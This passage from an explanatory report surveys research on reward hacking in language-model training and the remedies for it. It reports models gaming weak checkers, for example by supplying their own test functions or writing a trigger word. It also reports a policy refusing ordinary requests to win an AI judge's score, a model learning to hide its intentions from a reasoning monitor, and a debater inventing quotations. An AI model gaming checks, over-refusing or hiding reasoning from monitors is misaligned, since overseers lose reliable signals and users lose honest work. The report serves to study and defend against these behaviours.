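The ranking misled readers mainly because it was for a customized model and not the one they got, which would have been a problem even with a perfect judge. The votes may have fairly measured how much visitors liked the customized model, and what people prefer is part of what a chatbot's developer wants to achieve. The case resembles judge exploitation in that a developer optimized for a score and the score then gave a false impression, but here the votes came from people.

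Arena distinguishes these rankings from Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 test items scored by an AI judge, with no human votes. Liu and colleagues' Llama policy did well on Arena-Hard by refusing ordinary requests. Such refusals would probably not win many human votes.

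## Trials of remedies: tying the reward back to facts

Wahi's main remedy was to give simple programs a veto over the AI model that reviewed changes to an agent's instructions. The programs check, for example, that the new instructions still produce output in the right format and don't tell the agent to open files. Over about fifty rounds of rewriting, these and similar automatic checks blocked or reversed 13 changes. Many remedies for judge exploitation also make part of the reward depend on something the policy can't change by producing more persuasive output. They differ in how directly that part of the reward measures the facts the judge is supposed to assess. A rule against opening files stops an agent from copying saved answers, but it doesn't test whether a contract clause is legal.

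### Programs, answer keys and proofs

In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the facts directly, replacing the judge. These checkers also make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of them. Programs that compare an answer with a key mostly err by rejecting right answers, such as "0.5" when the key has "1/2". In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers they accept are right, but they reject 7% to 14% of right answers. On general science questions, they reject about half of the right answers. Unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs, more often err by accepting incorrect programs. In one study, an automated attacker found incorrect patches that passed the tests for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs.

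If errors are random, a simple formula gives their effect. A wrong answer earns a reward as often as the checker wrongly accepts it, a right answer earns one unless the checker wrongly rejects it, and training learns from the difference:

J = 1 − false-positive rate − share of right answers rejected

On one set of competition problems, a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones, so J, which is 1 minus the two error rates, was 0.90. An AI judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, so its J was 0.50. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) concludes that more training can't help if J is zero or negative, and that random errors mostly just slow learning if J is positive. In one experiment in the review, a Qwen model's accuracy rose from 5% to 72% even though researchers had reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. With correct rewards it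 reached 76%. A Llama model collapsed with only 30% reversed, so training can fail even when J is positive.

The formula fails when the policy can trigger the errors. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested this with deliberately faulty checkers on arithmetic tasks. Accuracy reached 85.6% after training with a correct checker, but ended at 0.6% with a checker that could be fooled by the word "python". Using a correct checker on every tenth step turned some permanent plateaus into delays. Preventing a collapse required one on every second step, and even then the policy kept writing the trigger word.

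Proof checkers are the strictest of these programs. Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, can certify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means the same as the original question. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used Lean to repair the majority-vote reward. The model's samples vote for an answer, and those that gave the winning answer earn a reward only if a separate system can prove that answer in Lean. When the attempt is inconclusive, the method drops the winning answer and takes its training signal from the other answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, one model trained this way averaged 35.40 on nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 for training on true answers. It did so even though only 84.5% of the answers that passed the proof step were right.

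Outside mathematics, a source document can help tie the reward to facts. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), the judge receives a source passage and a rubric, while the policy receives only the question. The judge can then compare an answer with the passage instead of relying on what it learned in training. But it still has to interpret the passage, and the paper's main test on unseen questions used the same judge. A consistent misreading would therefore raise both the training reward and the test score.

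### Votes weighted by tool results

Many tasks have no answer key but contain steps that a computer can check. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, March 2026) added such checks to majority voting. A second model turns the calculations in each sampled answer into a short Python program, runs it, and compares the result with the answer. An answer that passes gets several votes, five in the best setting, and any other answer gets one. Training then rewards every sample that matches the winning answer.

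Suppose 30 of 64 samples share a wrong answer and 15 give the right one. A plain vote rewards the wrong answer. But if each sample that passes the check counts as five votes, and 8 of the 15 right samples and 3 of the 30 wrong ones pass, the right answer wins by 47 votes to 42.

Liao and colleagues compared checked voting with plain voting for five models on three mathematics benchmarks. Checked voting was more accurate in all 15 cases, by 0.6 to 5.0 percentage points, though some of these gains are smaller than the variation between runs. The largest gain was for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, whose accuracy on AIME problems rose from 15.8% to 20.8%. On logic puzzles that an automatic solver could check, plain voting lowered accuracy from 52% to 49%, while checked voting raised it to 79%.

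The checks were poor. For the three policies that the researchers examined, only 25% to 39% of the answers that passed were right. The checks could still help because right answers were rare to begin with, and probably also because wrong answers that pass tend to differ from one another, so their extra votes are split. Counting only the answers that passed worked less reliably, since the check also failed many right ones. When a very weak model wrote the programs, the votes were less stable than under plain voting. The method should be much better at catching arithmetic slips than misread questions, because a program that copies a mistaken plan will reproduce its answer.

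Checking every sample requires 61% more generated text if the number of samples stays at 64. But 16 checked samples gave better results than 64 unchecked ones, with 60% less text.

### Spending a few gold labels well

A developer who can afford gold labels for only some questions has to choose which ones to label. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, study this choice in majority-vote training. They measure a label's value by the distance between the advantages GRPO calculates with and without it. Suppose ten of sixteen samples share a wrong answer. If the other six are right, the label reverses every advantage, and the distance is 8. If the other six are also wrong, the label sets every advantage to zero, and the distance is 4. When the majority answer is right, the label changes nothing, and the distance is 0.

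Calculating this distance requires the label, so the CARE method trains a small network to predict it. The network sorts questions into three groups. Questions with the most trustworthy votes stay in training, the most valuable questions get gold labels, and CARE discards the rest. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

| Model | Votes only | Votes, with gold labels for a random 20% | CARE, with gold labels for 20% | Gold labels for all |
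|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 23.2% | 22.9% | 25.7% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 32.0% | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.5% | 35.5% | 43.6% | 44.6% |

Labelling a random 20% of questions hardly helped because the model still trained on its own votes for the other 80%, including the wrong ones. Training on the labelled 20% alone worked better than training on the labels and votes together. Much of CARE's advantage may therefore come from discarding votes. *TraPO* (2025) also uses labelled questions to decide which votes to trust on unlabelled ones, and reports results close to those from full labelling with only 10% of the data labelled.

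Developers can also use gold labels to catch exploitation that has already begun. The spot-check theorems concern how many checks make honest work worth an agent's effort, but in GRPO it matters just as much which outputs the developer checks and what happens to those that fail. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, trained a model on programming problems with a weak check that it could exploit by supplying its own test function. A stronger check ran the real tests on some of the accepted answers. About a quarter of the model's answers were already exploiting the weak check when these audits began.

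Suppose four of sixteen answers fool the weak check and the other twelve fail. Each of the four gets an advantage of about 1.7. If the audit catches all four and gives them the same reward as a failure, all sixteen rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the group. Li and colleagues instead set the reward for a caught answer as far below the reward for a failure as the reward for a pass is above it, which reverses the advantages. They also audited the groups with the fewest accepted answers first, because an answer that fools the check and escapes the audit earns the largest advantage there.

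With a budget for checking a third of the accepted answers, this method removed nearly all the cheating within about ten steps. Random checks with the same budget and penalty left cheating at 36% to 56% of answers, close to the 53% without any audits. The extra penalty was also necessary, because cheating stayed at 46% when the researchers checked the right groups but gave caught answers only the reward for failure. Checking a fifth of accepted answers was enough, but checking a tenth left cheating at 40% to 45%. In a second task, the method used 28% of the labels a full audit uses and came within about two points of its accuracy.

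These runs lasted only 40 steps, with models of 3 and 4 billion parameters. Li and colleagues also assume that the stronger check is reliable and that its errors don't depend on the policy. If the check had blind spots, the penalties would push the policy toward them.

### Correcting and refreshing the judge

A developer can use gold labels to correct the judge's overall bias instead of checking outputs one by one. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, estimate how AI preferences differ from human ones and adjust the training for the difference. On summaries, dialogue and a test of emotional tone, their method came close to the results of training on human labels alone. The correction becomes less reliable if the policy's outputs no longer resemble those used to estimate it.

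That match weakens as training proceeds, which is the main argument for updating a judge on the policy's current outputs. *Cooper* (2025) compares a fixed reward model with one trained alongside the policy, using mathematics problems. With the fixed model, accuracy fell from 58% to below 52% around step 120, as the reward jumped to nearly its maximum. Updating the reward model prevented this collapse. The reward stayed near one half, and accuracy ended at 58.05%, barely above its peak with the fixed model.

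A developer can also train a judge on the outputs that fooled it. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, this cut the number of wrong answers accepted during training from an average of 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge. A new search still found short texts that the improved judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time. This training therefore protects better against known weaknesses than unknown ones, and the developer has to keep looking for more.

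Refreshing a judge doesn't by itself add facts. A judge refitted on its own ratings can drift further from the truth each round, as in the earlier calculation with a constant bias. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that external human preferences are still necessary and warns that a judge and a policy trained together may just settle into a new, less visible form of exploitation.

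### Limiting the pressure on a signal

Some measures leave the reward signal unchanged and limit how strongly the policy can optimize for it. The most common is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a penalty of weight β, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(reward ÷ β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a judge always accepts a certain wrong answer, which starts at 1%, and rejects everything else, that answer's share rises to 7% when β is 0.5 and to 60% when β is 0.2. A right answer that started at 1% would rise by exactly as much if it were the only one accepted, so the penalty limits learning as much as exploitation. *Rate or Fate?* says roughly that the penalty can prevent an extreme collapse but can't make a misleading checker informative.

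Early stopping has a similar limit, because only gold labels can show when accuracy has peaked. A small labelled test set, like the one Shafayat and colleagues held out, is enough. The labels never enter the reward, but they still tie training to the facts, because the developer uses them to choose which version of the model to keep.

Ensembles, which combine several judges, remove errors only if the judges don't share them. This is why ensembles failed in Yue and Vance's experiments. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine frontier judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. More sophisticated ways to combine correlated judges worked well in one study but helped little in another. Neither study used the combined verdicts to train a policy.

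A detector looks for signs of exploitation during training. Wang and colleagues added known biases to a judge, then gave an AI agent the training records of the six runs in which the policy exploited them. The agent could see the outputs and the total scores, but not which bias the researchers had added. It compared early outputs with late ones, guessed what had changed, and estimated when the change began. Its estimates were off by an average of 20 steps. Simpler monitors that looked at each step separately missed the exploitation in three of the six runs. Every run contained exploitation, so this test doesn't measure false alarms. The developer also still has to fix any problem the agent finds.

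Fixes to the reward can be automated. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), one model looks for new tricks in highly rewarded outputs and writes a rule against each, and a judge then penalizes outputs that break the rules. Because the detector is now part of the reward, the policy can learn to evade it. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model trained against a monitor of its reasoning learned to hide its intentions. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), the judge that scores outputs for signs of exploitation is told to go by what a response does, not what it claims to do. That should help against false explanations, but not against tricks the judge fails to recognize.

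### Debate as a reward

Debate gives a second agent a reason to find errors that a judge would miss. Kenton and colleagues trained one model to play both "Alice", who solves a mathematics problem, and "Bob", who critiques her solution. A weaker judge reads the solution and the critique, then votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right. If six votes favour Alice, her reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25.

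With Bob, Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level, whereas without him it had peaked at 72.6% and then fallen. Debate closed 45% of the gap between the peak without Bob and the accuracy reached by training on true answers. The judge's verdicts also remained about as informative as they had been at the start. Kenton and colleagues consider this stability more valuable than the two extra points, because a developer without the true answers can't tell when accuracy peaks. Competition alone doesn't explain the result, since exploitation began sooner when the judge was shown two solutions and asked which was better than when it was shown single solutions.

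Debate has no anchor in the strict sense, since Alice's and Bob's rewards come entirely from an AI judge's votes. Its link to the facts is the judge's ability to check a specific objection. A judge that overlooks a skipped step in a long solution may recognize the gap once Bob points to it. Debate rewards accuracy only if the judge finds it easier to recognize a real error Bob points out than to spot a false objection. In that case, Bob earns more by finding real errors, and Alice earns more by not making any.

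Bob's behaviour shows how weak the link between reward and facts can be. In early trials without a word limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased toward long texts. Limits of 50 to 150 words fixed this but left less room to explain subtle errors. When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob often invented quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting Alice reply to the critique largely made up for the weaker judge. In another test, the researchers used gold labels to reward Bob for leading the judge to the correct verdict. He learned this slowly, although he could learn to recognize the correct verdict himself, so the judge seems to have been the bottleneck.

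Debate also made training less efficient, because only half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems and the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable. They also had an answer key to evaluate each version of the game. Without one, they would still have seen Bob's sudden dominance, but they might have missed a subtler imbalance. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive arguments to be harder to tell from sound ones in subjective fields, where developers most need an alternative to answer keys.

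### Outcomes that arrive later

Markets eventually provide checks of their own. A customer returns a watch that doesn't match its description, an asset pays out, or a predicted event happens. When an agent's payoff depends on such an outcome, its coordination weight falls below 1.

Suppose that out of every hundred shoppers who read an honest product description, 50 buy the product and 3 of them return it. With an exaggerated description, 57 buy it and 12 return it. A seller who earns a fee for each sale makes more by exaggerating. If the seller has to repay the fee on returns, the honest description earns more, 47 fees instead of 45.

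The simulated markets offer some indirect support. The largest bubbles formed in the market where agents earned money only for predicting the price, not in the one where the experimenters bought back every share at its true value. The two markets also differed in other ways, so the comparison was not a controlled test of delayed outcomes.

A delayed outcome can influence an agent only if the agent's reward is set after the outcome is known. An AI seller retrained each month on that month's sales resembles the short-lived traders in the model by Allen and colleagues, because returns that arrive six weeks later don't affect its reward. Developers of forecasting systems can avoid the wait by asking a system about events that have already happened but are too recent to be in its training data, as long as the system can't look up the results.

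Outcomes also reveal some faults much better than others. Buyers notice the wrong colour at once, but few can ever find out whether a food supplement worked. Products that nobody buys also generate no returns, so an agent can keep underrating a good product without ever seeing evidence of its mistake.

### Competition among misaligned providers

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) argues that a user can be well served even if every AI provider's aims differ from hers. Its example is a doctor who consults several AI systems, each sponsored by a drug company. Every system prefers better treatments but also favours its sponsor's drug.

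Their condition is that some weighted combination of the providers' aims comes close to the user's own:

user's benefit ≈ w₁ × (provider 1's benefit) + w₂ × (provider 2's benefit) + … + a constant

The weights cannot be negative. Suppose drug 1 is worth 0.6 to a patient and drug 2 is worth 0.8, and each provider adds 0.1 to the value of its own drug and subtracts 0.1 from its rival's. Averaging the two providers' aims equally then gives exactly the patient's benefit, because the biases cancel.

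Suppose both systems lead the doctor to prescribe drug 1, which the second provider values at 0.5. If that provider gave her honest advice, she would prescribe drug 2, which it values at 0.9, so it has good reason to switch. In general, if the user could do better, the weighted combination could also be higher, and at least one provider must gain by helping her, so a state in which she is badly served is not an equilibrium.

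Collina and colleagues prove three versions of this result. In the first, the user talks to every system, and the result holds if a perfectly aligned system could have led her to the best decision. The second weakens that assumption but has the user talk to the systems in a fixed, truthful way. In the third, she evaluates all the providers and then uses only the one that serves her best, which requires no further assumptions about what she and the systems know.

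The condition fails when the providers share a bias. If both companies' systems also add 0.2 to the value of any drug compared with exercise, every combination of their aims overrates drugs in the same proportion. More providers help only if some have the opposite bias. Collina and colleagues tested the condition with up to 100 variants of an AI model on ethical judgments and film ratings, and with real survey answers from people and models. A weighted combination matched the target opinions substantially better than the best single model did. The researchers knew the target and could search for suitable weights, so the test shows that such weights existed, but not whether real competition would reach the same result. They also simulated competition in small games, where users did at least as well as the theory predicted.

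The theorems assume that providers commit to how their systems will behave and don't act together. AI sellers in Anthropic's pricing game did coordinate, without talking to each other. The third theorem also requires the user to measure how well each provider serves her. A doctor can do this by following up on her patients. If she instead judges providers by how convincing their advice sounds, they are competing for her approval again, and the theorem no longer applies.

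### Tasks without a timely check

For some tasks, such as writing a history essay, planning ten years of research or advising a government, no program, experiment or outcome can check the answer soon enough. The developer can still ask experts for gold labels, but a critic could object that an expert's verdict is just another opinion, and that replacing an AI judge with a human one only changes whose approval the policy is optimized for.

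The objection that gold labels are judgments is correct. Someone wrote every answer key, and Gupta and Joshi cite findings that 11% of the reference solutions in a widely used programming benchmark are wrong. A model produced most of the labels in Wahi's benchmark of code quality. The gold judge that Liu and colleagues used was also an AI model, and a policy learned to fool it without training directly on its scores.

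A fallible label can still be useful, as long as its errors are independent of the signal that the policy is optimizing. Suppose a human reader misjudges a fifth of all essays, good and bad alike, for reasons unrelated to the policy's tricks. If the share of good essays falls from 70% to 40%, the share she approves falls from 62% to 44%, so she detects the decline. An AI judge may agree with experts on 95% of ordinary essays and yet accept anything that contains a certain flattering phrase. As the policy learns the phrase, the judge's approval rate rises toward 100%, so the human is the better check here despite being less accurate on ordinary essays. The label-flipping experiment by Wilson and colleagues supports the same point for training, since random errors left the direction of the updates intact, while the same number of errors with a common cause changed it.

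Human reviewers are independent of an AI judge only to the extent that they don't share its biases. If both overrate a confident tone, a policy trained on the judge's scores will mislead the reviewers too. Reviewers who check an essay's sources, or who have much more time than usual, are probably less susceptible than those who go by a first impression.

Reviewers also become less independent when their verdicts are used in training. Once a developer rewards a policy for those verdicts, it can gain reward by exploiting the reviewers' weaknesses, as the robot hand did when it only appeared to grasp an object. The developer can slow this down by keeping some verdicts out of training. Wahi hid 19 of 100 contract cases, along with their results, from the models that rewrote the instructions. Over one run, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the other 81 cases and by 10.5 points on the hidden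 ones, which is fair evidence that the improvement did not come only from tricks specific to the training cases. The hidden cases could not have revealed a mistake that the judge made on both sets. To find one, someone who had no part in producing the score has to read the outputs.
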